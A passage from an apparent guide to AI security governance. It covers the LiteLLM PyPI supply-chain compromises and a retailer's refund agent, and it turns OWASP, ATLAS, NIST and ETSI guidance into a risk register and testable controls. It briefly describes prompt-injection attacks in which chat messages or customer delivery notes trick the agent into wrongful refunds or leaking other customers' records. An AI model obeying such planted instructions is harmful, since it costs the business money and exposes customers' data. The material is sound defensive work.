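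The releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the files 1 hour and 12 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI received the uploads and quarantined them. A company that searched its records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection, though LiteLLM sensibly told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

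PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two releases. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so roughly 46% of installations included the malicious code. PyPI estimates 40–50% and concludes that this share of installations fetched the newest version available.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost secrets. Download counts don't show this, because one automated build may download the same library dozens of times a day. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, refers to hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Domains and pipelines are different units, so neither count can be used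 to confirm the other.

According to LiteLLM's update, companies did not receive the malicious files if they stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, installed from the public source code, or used LiteLLM's own cloud service. The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was also safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies, which means fixing the exact versions to install. But a company that had never chosen LiteLLM could still receive the malware if another library installed LiteLLM automatically. A company that listed only the libraries its own engineers had picked would not have known to check for it.

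The retailer's engineers had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 in a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library. Their build log for 24 March shows only that version. When the corporate customer asked about the incident, the retailer sent both records the same afternoon. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a lock file, because the installer cannot tell whether someone has swapped a library's file.

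Pinning can leave a company running a version with unpatched flaws. LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks access keys, so a company that stayed pinned to version 1.82.6 avoided the malware but remained vulnerable. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This gives other people time to discover malware, but it delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for vulnerabilities and let security updates through early.

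### What LiteLLM's certificates could have shown

TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website described the company as certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A Type 2 report covers how controls operated over a period, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Delve, a compliance company then facing accusations about its practices, had handled the certification work.

SOC 2 criteria cover vendor management, so a careful auditor might have asked how LiteLLM vetted the tools in its release pipeline. The auditor might also have sampled past releases, checked who approved each one and asked where the publishing token was kept. These checks could have revealed the unpinned scanner and the long-lived token, and this attack might have failed if LiteLLM had fixed either one.

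But the attacker bypassed the process that an auditor would have examined. Even a perfect report on every release up to 23 March would not have covered a file that a stranger uploaded on 24 March. Customers needed a check at installation, and a pinned version with a hash provides one. The hash proves that the file is the same one the engineers approved earlier, though not that the file is good.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* described short-lived publishing credentials, a separate repository for releases and digital signatures on Docker images. A second attack, in October, got past all of these. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key.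 The attacker used it to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and pointed the official pipeline at a malicious copy of the software.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. With the owner's token, the attacker could have removed the rule anyway. A SOC 2 report for the period to the end of September could have described the stricter rule accurately and still have been out of date that week. But an auditor who followed up a sample of leaked keys might have found the one that nobody had revoked.

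LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0. The valid signature therefore proved where the release came from, but not that LiteLLM's staff had intended to publish it. Comparing the package with the public source would have been a better way to detect the tampering. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports an added line and three added files that were in no public version of the code. This comparison still takes some judgement, because LiteLLM's legitimate releases also differed from the source in small, harmless ways.

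Markovic reported that in October the attacker also replaced the official Docker images, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". Companies that had concluded in March that the Docker image was the safe choice could therefore have installed the malware. Companies that had pinned an earlier image by its hash or waited three days before installing a new release were safe, since LiteLLM and PyPI removed everything within three hours.

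### The retailer's inventory

The retailer now lists everything inside its boundary and notes who can supply evidence about each item.

| Item | Record | Evidenced by |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | System card; dated version name returned with each reply | Supplier |
| Model's training data | General description only | Not evidenced |
| Security of the model service | Provider's SOC 2 report | Supplier |
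| Retailer's key to the model service | No sign that anyone has replaced it since launch | Not evidenced |
| System prompt and returns policy | Change history with approvals | Retailer |
| Order records, including delivery notes that customers write | No test of whether instructions hidden in a note affect the agent | Not evidenced |
| Refund tool and its $200 limit | Configuration export and quarterly tests | Retailer |
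| Order lookup tool | No test of whether the agent can open another customer's order | Not evidenced |
| Chat program and software libraries, including LiteLLM | Lock file with hashes, and build logs | Retailer |
| Hosting | Cloud host's SOC 2 report | Supplier |
| Employees who can change the agent | Access list, reviewed every quarter | Retailer |
| Contractor who maintains the chat program | Contract, but no list of who holds logins | Not evidenced |

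A part of the system marked "not evidenced" may still be secure. The order lookup tool, for example, may work perfectly, but the retailer can't yet show that it does. The retailer can replace the key and get a list of logins from the contractor within a week, but the delivery notes and the lookup tool need proper tests. The supplier will probably decline to say more about its training data, and the retailer should keep a dated record of the refusal.

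## From a list of vulnerabilities to a decision about risk

The inventory shows the retailer where evidence is missing, but not which gap matters most. Engineers often look for the answer in a vulnerability catalogue, a published list of known weaknesses or attack methods. The best-known catalogues for AI come from OWASP, MITRE and NIST.

### How the catalogues choose their entries

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the 2026 edition. The right-hand column below applies each entry to the retailer.

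| Rank | Entry | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A customer's message talks the agent into a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The agent reads out somebody else's order |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The agent has permissions that its job doesn't require |
| 4 | Supply chain | A malicious release of LiteLLM steals the retailer's keys |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the supplier's training data |
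| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone floods the agent with long messages and runs up the bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | The agent misstates the returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The agent reveals its system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Nothing, because the agent doesn't search documents by meaning |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The website runs code that the agent put in a reply |

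Until this year, the order depended entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the leaders didn't want an unusual year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of experts.

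This weighting helps explain how prompt injection can rank first with so few recorded incidents. On a hypothetical ten-point scale, a risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the data scores 7.5 overall, while a risk with 6 from the voters and 10 from the data scores 7. By contrast, misinformation appears often in the incident records but worried the voters less.

A high place on the list therefore mostly means that experts are worried, so the list is a sensible guide to what engineers should study first. But the retailer can't calculate a probability even from the incident data, because nobody has counted the systems that ran all year without an incident.

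OWASP (2025) released a separate list for AI agents in December. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it, and OWASP presents it as a starting point for reducing risk. Its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, includes cases in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data.

MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, but it does not rank them. Outsiders can propose entries, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits banks, security companies and Microsoft among the recent contributors. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 84 by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A company that cites ATLAS in its records should note which version it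 used.

ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research. "Demonstrated" techniques have worked on a realistic system or in a red team exercise, where testers play the attacker. "Realized" techniques are ones that a real attacker has used in an incident. A technique that one attacker used once and a technique that thousands use every day are both "realized", so the levels don't measure likelihood.

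NIST's taxonomy is more like a dictionary. Hamin and five co-authors published the current final edition, AI 100-2, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November that focuses on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The contents come from a literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research. The draft uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the 2025 edition used "AI", so the retailer's refund program is an "agentic SI system" in its vocabulary.

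The fake finance notice from the retailer's tests fits both OWASP lists, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy. A company that copied all four into a spreadsheet would record the same danger four times. OWASP says its 2026 LLM list includes mappings to ATLAS, NIST and the agent list, which help find the duplicates. The opposite mistake, treating prompt injection as a single risk, is more serious because an attack could cost $200 or many millions depending on what the agent can reach.

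The retailer can't use the catalogues to work out how often people will attack its agent or what a successful attack would cost. It also can't use them to decide which manager should deal with the problem, by when, or whether to pay for a fix or live with the risk. It needs a risk process to settle these questions.

### From an entry to a decision

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and applies throughout. Map establishes what the system is for and what could go wrong. Measure assesses those risks, and Manage covers choosing and carrying out a response. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals don't affect the four functions, so a company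 can probably organise its records around them now.

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, breaks the same work into smaller steps, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Both are guidance, so ISO 31000 was never meant to support certification, even if a supplier advertises an "ISO 31000 certificate". The retailer follows the ISO steps and keeps a record of each.

The first step is to establish context, which is part of NIST's map function. The retailer writes a one-page context statement covering the agent's purpose, the system boundary, who could be hurt by a failure and how much loss the company will tolerate. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, uses a similar order in its framework for bank examiners, placing purpose and permitted use before risk classification.

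The board already limits wrongful refunds to $5,000 a month. Before anyone makes an estimate, it adds a second limit that no single successful attack on the agent should be able to cost more than $250,000.

The next step, identification, is also part of map. The team compares the catalogues with its inventory and lists the risks, each with a cause, an event and a consequence. One entry reads: "A chat message persuades the agent to refund an order that doesn't qualify, and the retailer loses up to $200." In another, an attacker uses the same kind of message to extract customers' records. The team also records which catalogue entries it ruled out and why, so that an auditor can see, for example, that it considered vector and embedding weaknesses before ruling them out.

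Analysis, which belongs to NIST's measure function, estimates the size of each risk. The board's earlier paper guessed at 400 attempted frauds a month and treated them all as prompt injection. Staff have since read a sample of suspicious conversations and found that most contained ordinary lies about damaged parcels. Only about 20 a month tried to give the agent instructions. In the tests, 3% of runs ended in a wrongful refund, but real attackers can adapt their wording, so the team assumes 5%. The expected loss, meaning the average over many months, is:

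20 attempts × 5% × $200 = $200 a month

Suppose the sales director wants the agent to handle furniture returns and asks for a refund cap of $5,000. The attack and the catalogue entry stay the same, but the expected loss becomes:

20 attempts × 5% × $5,000 = $5,000 a month

The higher cap also makes bad months much worse. With the $200 cap, the retailer would lose $4,000 if all 20 attempts succeeded, which is within the board's limit. With the $5,000 cap, two successes would break the limit, and the chance of two or more in any month is about 26%. A higher cap would probably attract more attackers too.

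Suppose the agent's order lookup tool can open 300,000 customer records. If a leak costs $50 per customer, an attacker who extracts all of them causes a loss of $15 million, nearly a fifth of the retailer's annual revenue. This would take a more elaborate attack than a fake finance notice, and the team guesses the chance is one in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is then $15,000 a year, about six times that of the refund risk. But the average is a poor guide here, because almost every year would pass without a loss, while a single leak might close the company. The team's analysis note therefore gives the worst plausible loss as well as the average, with the source of each figure.

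In the evaluation step, which falls under manage, the retailer compares these results with the board's limits. The refund risk is acceptable with a $200 cap, but with a $5,000 cap it would exceed the monthly limit about three times a year, so the retailer turns down the sales director's request. A leak of all the records would cost 60 times the single-attack limit, so it goes at the top of the list even though it will probably never happen. The record of this step is the ranked list, with a reason for each position.

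Treatment means choosing what to do about a risk. The retailer could remove the lookup tool, add a filter that makes attacks succeed less often, narrow the tool's permissions so that a successful attack does less damage, buy insurance, or leave things as they are. ReversingLabs reported that the leaders of the OWASP project recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone manipulates the model. The retailer follows this advice and decides to limit the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders. As a result, a customer who asks about a gift that somebody else bought will have to wait for a member of staff. The treatment plan records the choice, this drawback, the person responsible and the deadline.

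The board then accepts the residual risk. ISO 31000 includes this step in risk treatment, but a separate, dated record is useful because it shows that somebody chose to accept the risk.

Finally, the retailer reviews the risk every six months, and sooner if the model, tools or permissions change or an attack succeeds. It records each review in a dated note, even if nothing has changed, so that an auditor can see the review took place.

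### One complete entry

The results go into a risk register, the list of an organisation's identified risks, with the owner, rating and treatment of each. The retailer's entry for the customer records reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent open other customers' records and send them out |
| Catalogue entries | OWASP LLM list 2026: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency. ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection |
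| Ways in | Chat messages; delivery notes that customers write |
| Existing controls | None with test results |
| Likelihood before treatment | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, with 1 in 1,000 as the best guess. Basis: the judgement of two engineers and the fraud manager; no incident data |
| Loss before treatment | Up to $15 million (300,000 customers at $50 each) |
| Rating before treatment | Unacceptable: above the board's limit of $250,000 for one attack |
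| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Treatment | The lookup service will open only the orders of the customer who is logged in. Cost: $4,000 a year |
| Deadline | 15 January 2027 |
| Until then | The lookup service refuses to open more than five customers' records in one conversation |
| Residual risk | Someone with a stolen password can get the agent to show that customer's orders, at about $50 a case. The thief could also read them on the website. Entry 12 covers programming faults in the lookup service |
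| Decision | Reduce. On 3 December 2026 the board approved the treatment and accepted the residual risk, provided that the lookup service passes its tests |
| Next review | 3 June 2027, or after any change to the model, the lookup tool or its permissions |

The catalogues supplied one line of this entry and helped describe the risk, and the retailer had to work out everything else. The temporary limit of five records is crude, but an attacker would need more than 1,000 successful conversations to pass $250,000, and staff would have a good chance of noticing.

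### Guesses, grids and paperwork

These probabilities are guesses. The retailer can't be sure that 20 people a month attack its agent, because it can count only the attempts its staff recognise. Multiplying one guess by another gives a precise-looking answer that may be badly wrong.

The retailer can use ranges instead of single figures. Suppose there are between 10 and 100 attempts a month and between 1% and 20% of them succeed. With the $200 cap, the expected loss is between $20 and $4,000 a month. The top figure is 200 times the bottom one, but both are below the board's limit, so the retailer can keep the $200 cap without knowing more. With the $5,000 cap, the range is $500 to $100,000, and the right decision depends on where the expected loss falls in that range. The retailer should either find out more before raising the cap or keep it at $200.

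Ranges can be wrong too, so the board's order to switch off the refund tool when losses pass $5,000 still matters. The order depends on actual losses rather than a forecast, but losses the retailer doesn't notice won't trigger it.

For the customer records, the range is so wide that it hardly helps. A chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100 means an expected loss between $1,500 and $150,000 a year. The team can instead work out how likely a leak would have to be for the $4,000 treatment to pay for itself:

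$4,000 ÷ $15,000,000 ≈ 0.027%, or about one in 3,750 a year

The team then only has to ask whether it is confident that the chance is lower than that. It has no data to justify such confidence, and a mistake could ruin the company.

Limiting the agent's permissions makes the guess matter much less. Once the lookup service gives the agent access to only one customer's orders, a fooled agent can expose about $50 worth of data per conversation, however often attackers succeed.

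According to ReversingLabs, Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agreed in principle with OWASP's advice to limit the damage but feared that companies would respond by adding more approval steps. He argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies a little with each run, and that companies would do better to detect failures quickly and learn from them. This is a good argument against asking a manager to approve every reply, but a weaker one against narrowing a database permission, which works without anyone predicting what the agent will do. The retailer would still benefit from faster detection, especially of wrongful refunds within the $200 cap, which no permission prevents.

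Scoring grids are harder to defend. Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply them and colour the result green, amber or red. Suppose the retailer scores likelihood as 5 for anything that happens at least monthly and 1 for anything rarer than once a century. It scores impact as 1 for losses under $1,000 and 5 for losses over $1 million. The refund risk scores 5 × 1 = 5, and the leak of 300,000 records scores 1 × 5 = 5, so a $200 loss and a $15 million loss get the same colour. The grid also doesn't show that the refund estimate rests on logs and tests, while the leak estimate rests on three people's opinions.

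Grids can even rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose losses between $10,000 and $100,000 score 3 for impact, and events that happen between once a decade and once a century score 2 for likelihood. A $50,000 loss every 50 years then scores 6, which is higher than the leak's score, although this loss averages $1,000 a year and the leak averages $15,000. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these faults are common to such grids, and that the grids can be "worse than useless" when the rarer events are also the more severe ones, as they are here.

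A grid is still a quick way to sort 80 possible risks in an afternoon, and most managers can read one without training. The retailer could use it for a first pass, as long as it separately examines every risk with the highest impact score, whatever its total score. For important decisions, the register should give the range in dollars and the basis for it.

The last complaint is that risk registers turn into paperwork. Someone copies the OWASP list into a spreadsheet, marks every row amber, names "IT" as the owner and updates the date once a year. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) warns that security risks often shrink to a checkbox exercise when teams lack a shared vocabulary, and recommends ATLAS as an aid to thinking through threats. A shared vocabulary probably helps engineers talk to each other, but it won't make anyone act on the risks in the register.

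An auditor or director can check for this problem by asking which entries have led someone to change a permission, a budget or a launch date. The retailer can point to the lookup tool and the refused $5,000 cap. If nobody can name an example, the register is probably a formality. Keeping the register short also helps, as does tying reviews to events the engineers will notice anyway, such as a new model.

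A risk register is more likely to matter if the people who control the budget read it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends feeding technology risk registers into the enterprise risk profile, which is the organisation's overview of all its risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms lets executives compare them with other risks. The retailer's directors could then compare a $15 million leak with a warehouse fire and decide which risk to spend the next $4,000 on. They would also need to know how uncertain each figure is, because the retailer's insurer has decades of data on fires and nobody has comparable data on AI agents.

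## Turning technical guidance into controls that can be tested

The retailer has decided which risks to reduce, and its engineers now have to build the controls and describe them. Published guidance offers advice such as "defend against prompt injection", but an auditor cannot test advice in this form. It does not specify whether the defence covers only chat messages or also the delivery notes that customers write, what the retailer does about either, or who is responsible for the defence. It also does not define failure. If one attack in 300 succeeds, the retailer can argue that it did defend the agent, and the auditor has no basis for disagreeing.

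A control that an auditor can test has six parts. The retailer's earlier statement about refund limits had the first four, and the payments team now adds the last two, a pass criterion and a record.

| Part | What it settles | In the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which inputs, systems and people the control covers | Every refund request from the agent |
| Action | What happens | The refund service refuses requests that break its rules on amount, customer or card |
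| Owner | Who answers for the control | Head of payments |
| Frequency | How often the control runs, and how often someone tests it | Runs on every request; the payments team tests it every quarter and after any change |
| Pass criterion | Which test result counts as success | The service refuses every forbidden request |
| Record | What remains for someone else to check | A dated log of the messages, requests and refusals, with the model version |

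The team should set the pass criterion before it runs the test, because people who have already seen a result tend to find it good enough. A control with all six parts can still be worthless. For example, "The chat program logs every message" is easy to test but doesn't stop any attack. Each control should therefore name the risk register entry it treats.

### How much guidance leaves out

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for organisations to assess risks but don't prescribe how. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps in NIST's framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy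 AI.

Five researchers read the documents line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, followed as written, could weaken security. They scored each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity, then sorted the concerns into four risk levels. Four industry experts reviewed some of the concerns, and the researchers kept a reviewed concern only if at least three experts agreed with it. The study counted 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI.

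An auditor would have to invent pass criteria for some guidance because its wording is vague. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, the ICO toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias, and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection.

The study is better known for its percentages. It reports that NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75% and the ICO toolkit 80%. It is natural to conclude that NIST's framework deals with the other 31%, but the formula measures something else:

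share "unaddressed" = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns

This is the share of the problems found that the researchers considered serious. A document with one problem, rated high, would score 100%, while one with 100 problems, ten of them rated high, would score 10%.

The percentages also don't match the study's own counts, which are 49 of 78 concerns for NIST (63%), 17 of 28 for ALTAI (61%) and 19 of 30 for the ICO toolkit (63%). By these counts, the three documents' percentages are nearly the same. One table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The abstract of the July 2025 revision by Madhavan and colleagues repeats the original percentages.

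Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on judgement, that the four experts saw only a subset of the concerns, chosen mainly for high risk, and that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. The researchers agreed closely about what to flag, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But nobody examined an organisation that followed any of the documents, so the study can't show that following them leaves a company insecure. One of its illustrations is the 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem, which happened years before any of the three documents existed.

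The researchers first judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer to be unenforceable because it was so vague. After talking to the experts, they accepted that a company could make it enforceable by documenting each consultation. A company can usually add the other parts missing from the guidance too.

### Three controls for the retailer

The retailer takes its guidance from ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

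**Tool permissions.** Under the standard, companies shall give an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and shall assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor can ask to see the risk assessment, but would have to guess which permissions the agent's job requires. The retailer's version leaves nothing to guess:

> From 15 January 2027, the order lookup service gives the agent only the orders of the customer logged in to the chat. The head of engineering owns this control. Every quarter, and after any change to the service, the agent or the model, testers log in as one customer and request 200 orders that belong to other customers. They send 100 requests through the agent and 100 directly to the service, using the agent's credentials. The control passes if the service returns none of the 200 orders. The testers keep the requests, the replies and an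 export of the service's settings for five years.

The requests sent directly to the lookup service matter most. If testers only ask the agent, the model may decline to look up a stranger's order, and the test will pass even if the permission is broken. A later model might not refuse, and a better-worded message might persuade the current one. Requiring zero unauthorized lookups is reasonable here because the lookup service is ordinary code.

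The head of customer service still owns the risk of a leak, but the head of engineering owns the control because only the engineers can change the service.

**Human approval.** Some customers are owed more than $200, and the retailer wants an employee to approve those refunds. A great deal of guidance recommends keeping "a human in the loop", but an employee who approves 300 requests a day without reading them is in the loop too. ETSI is more careful. Where a company relies on human oversight to control a risk, it shall build and verify technical measures that make the oversight reduce that risk. The retailer writes:

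> Only an employee can release a refund that takes the total refunded on an order above $200. The agent can add a request to the queue but cannot approve it. The reviewer sees the order record, the customer's messages and any earlier refunds, as well as the agent's summary. The head of customer service owns this control. Each month the fraud manager secretly adds 20 requests that break the returns policy, and the refund service is set never to pay them. The control passes if every refund above the threshold has an employee's approval and the reviewers reject at least 19 of the 20 planted requests. The service logs who decided each request, when, and what was on the screen.

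The reviewer needs the original records because an attacker who has fooled the agent may also have influenced its summary.

The planted requests test whether the reviewers are paying attention. Reviewers who approve one bad request in five have about a 7% chance of passing in a given month. A stricter criterion of 20 out of 20 would be unfair to good reviewers, since a team that catches 98% of bad requests would fail one month in three.

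**Re-testing after a model change.** ETSI has two relevant provisions. Companies shall "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", and developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The first is a requirement and the second only a recommendation, so a company in a hurry could argue that an update to a model it already uses falls under the second. Neither provision explains how large an update has to be, or which result is good enough. The retailer removes the ambiguity:

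> Every new version of the model, and every change to the system prompt or the agent's tools, must pass the 300-run refund test before it is used with customers. The head of payments owns this control. A version passes if the refund service refuses every request outside its limits and the agent pays wrongful refunds in no more than 15 runs. If a version fails, the retailer keeps the old one or, if the supplier has withdrawn it, keeps the refund tool off. The payments team records the version name, settings, messages, requests, date and who approved the switch.

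Fifteen of 300 runs is 5%, the success rate the retailer assumed when it estimated losses from refund fraud. If a new model did worse, the estimate in the risk register would be out of date. A model whose true rate of wrongful refunds is 8% would still pass the test about once in 30 attempts. That figure assumes the runs are independent, which is only roughly true because the testers send each wording five times.

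The chat program also compares the version name in each reply with the approved one and alerts the payments team if they differ. This check would not detect a supplier changing the model without changing its name, so the quarterly tests have to continue even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Where to find ready-made controls

A company can base some of its controls on existing sources. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a security standard must specify which components need protection, which threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection. Existing sources cover the first two much better than the third, and some of the most promising sources are unfinished.

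ETSI adopted its AI security standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that the standard's predecessor also had 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items. Much of the standard's content comes from a UK government code of practice. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that the government would update the code to match the new standard, and that a companion document for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development.

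The standard assigns most duties to "developers", who create or adapt AI systems, or to "system operators", who run them. The retailer is both, because it built the agent around the supplier's model and runs the agent. It therefore can't assume that a duty addressed to developers belongs to the supplier.

AI Standards Hub, a UK standards initiative, expects the standard to make it easier to produce evidence for audits and due diligence. It probably will, since a contract can name a fixed version and both sides can read the same text. But the standard sets no testing intervals or pass criteria for the retailer's three controls. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, and its catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation.

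NIST's control overlays should eventually be more specific. They start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of these controls contain blanks, such as "organization-defined frequency", for each organisation to fill in. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system, adds advice, and can change the wording or fill in the blanks. Organisations can choose how much of an overlay to use.

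In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of one overlay, with 11 sample controls. In the entry for vulnerability scanning, NIST filled in the blank for frequency. An organisation should scan when it deploys the system, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals based on its own risk assessment. The retailer could copy most of this into its re-testing control. However, the other ten samples only add discussion, without filling in blanks or changing the wording of the underlying controls. Under the entry on quality metrics, organisations should not deploy models that miss their quality targets, but each organisation sets its own.

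The outline also assumes the organisation has already adopted NIST's "moderate" baseline, a long list of controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Federal agencies are used to this baseline, but a retailer with 300 employees may never have looked at it. NIST asked reviewers whether the outline should make a different assumption.

NIST's control overlays for AI were still unfinished in early December 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, then offered a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, but no later draft. NIST had originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to the quarter that ended in June 2026, and the page shows that it missed this target too. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027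 if it has the resources.

The outline covers predictive AI, with examples about forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so it is a poor fit for a refund agent. The last volume in the planned order covers agents.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". On 20 October the project's name changed from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST did not alter the documents it had already published, so a company that cites them should give the title and date printed on the document, which may not match the project's new name.

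NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which KPMG thought could become a benchmark, is less specific than the overlays. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) arrange their guidance under the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. One outcome is that an organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and grants no more access than people and systems need. The Profile adds considerations for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Each company chooses its own controls, as it does under the framework itself.

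The Profile is still a preliminary draft, which NIST will revise before it issues an "initial public draft". Comments closed on 30 January 2026 and NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time among the main themes of a January meeting, along with ideas for more specific guidance. The retailer can sensibly use the draft to look for gaps, but it should not sign a contract that promises compliance with it.

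| Source | Sample requirement | What the retailer must add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risk | Named tools, owner, frequency, pass criterion, record | Final |
| NIST control overlays | Scan for vulnerabilities at deployment and after significant model changes | Scope, owner, pass criterion, record | Concept paper and one annotated outline, which does not cover agents |
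| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Define, enforce and review access permissions (an outcome from the underlying framework) | Almost everything, including the action | Preliminary draft, comments under review |

The retailer could also borrow from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard or the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The OWASP standard lists requirements for testers to verify, and the matrix sets out control objectives. The retailer would still have to add its own facts, such as its refund threshold and who runs its payments team.

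### What crosswalks save and what they hide

The retailer's customer, the California auditor and a European data protection authority may all ask how the retailer restricts access to customers' orders. A crosswalk matches their requirements so that the retailer can answer all three with one test. If all three ask about the same 30 controls, the retailer might need 30 tests instead of 90, and its engineers would spend far less time finding the same logs again.

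*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act into one set of categories. Requirements in the same category can still need different tests.

Most crosswalks would match ETSI's provision on permissions with the "Least Privilege" control in NIST's outline, because both limit access to what is necessary. But ETSI's provision covers what the AI system may do on other systems, while NIST's discussion begins with restricting the model itself to authorised people. A retailer could produce a complete and accurate list of the employees and programs allowed to use the model while its AI agent had permission to open 300,000 customer records. NIST's text does include AI agents among the identities that need limits, so a careful auditor would also ask about the agent's permissions. An auditor who worked only from the crosswalk might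 accept the list as sufficient.

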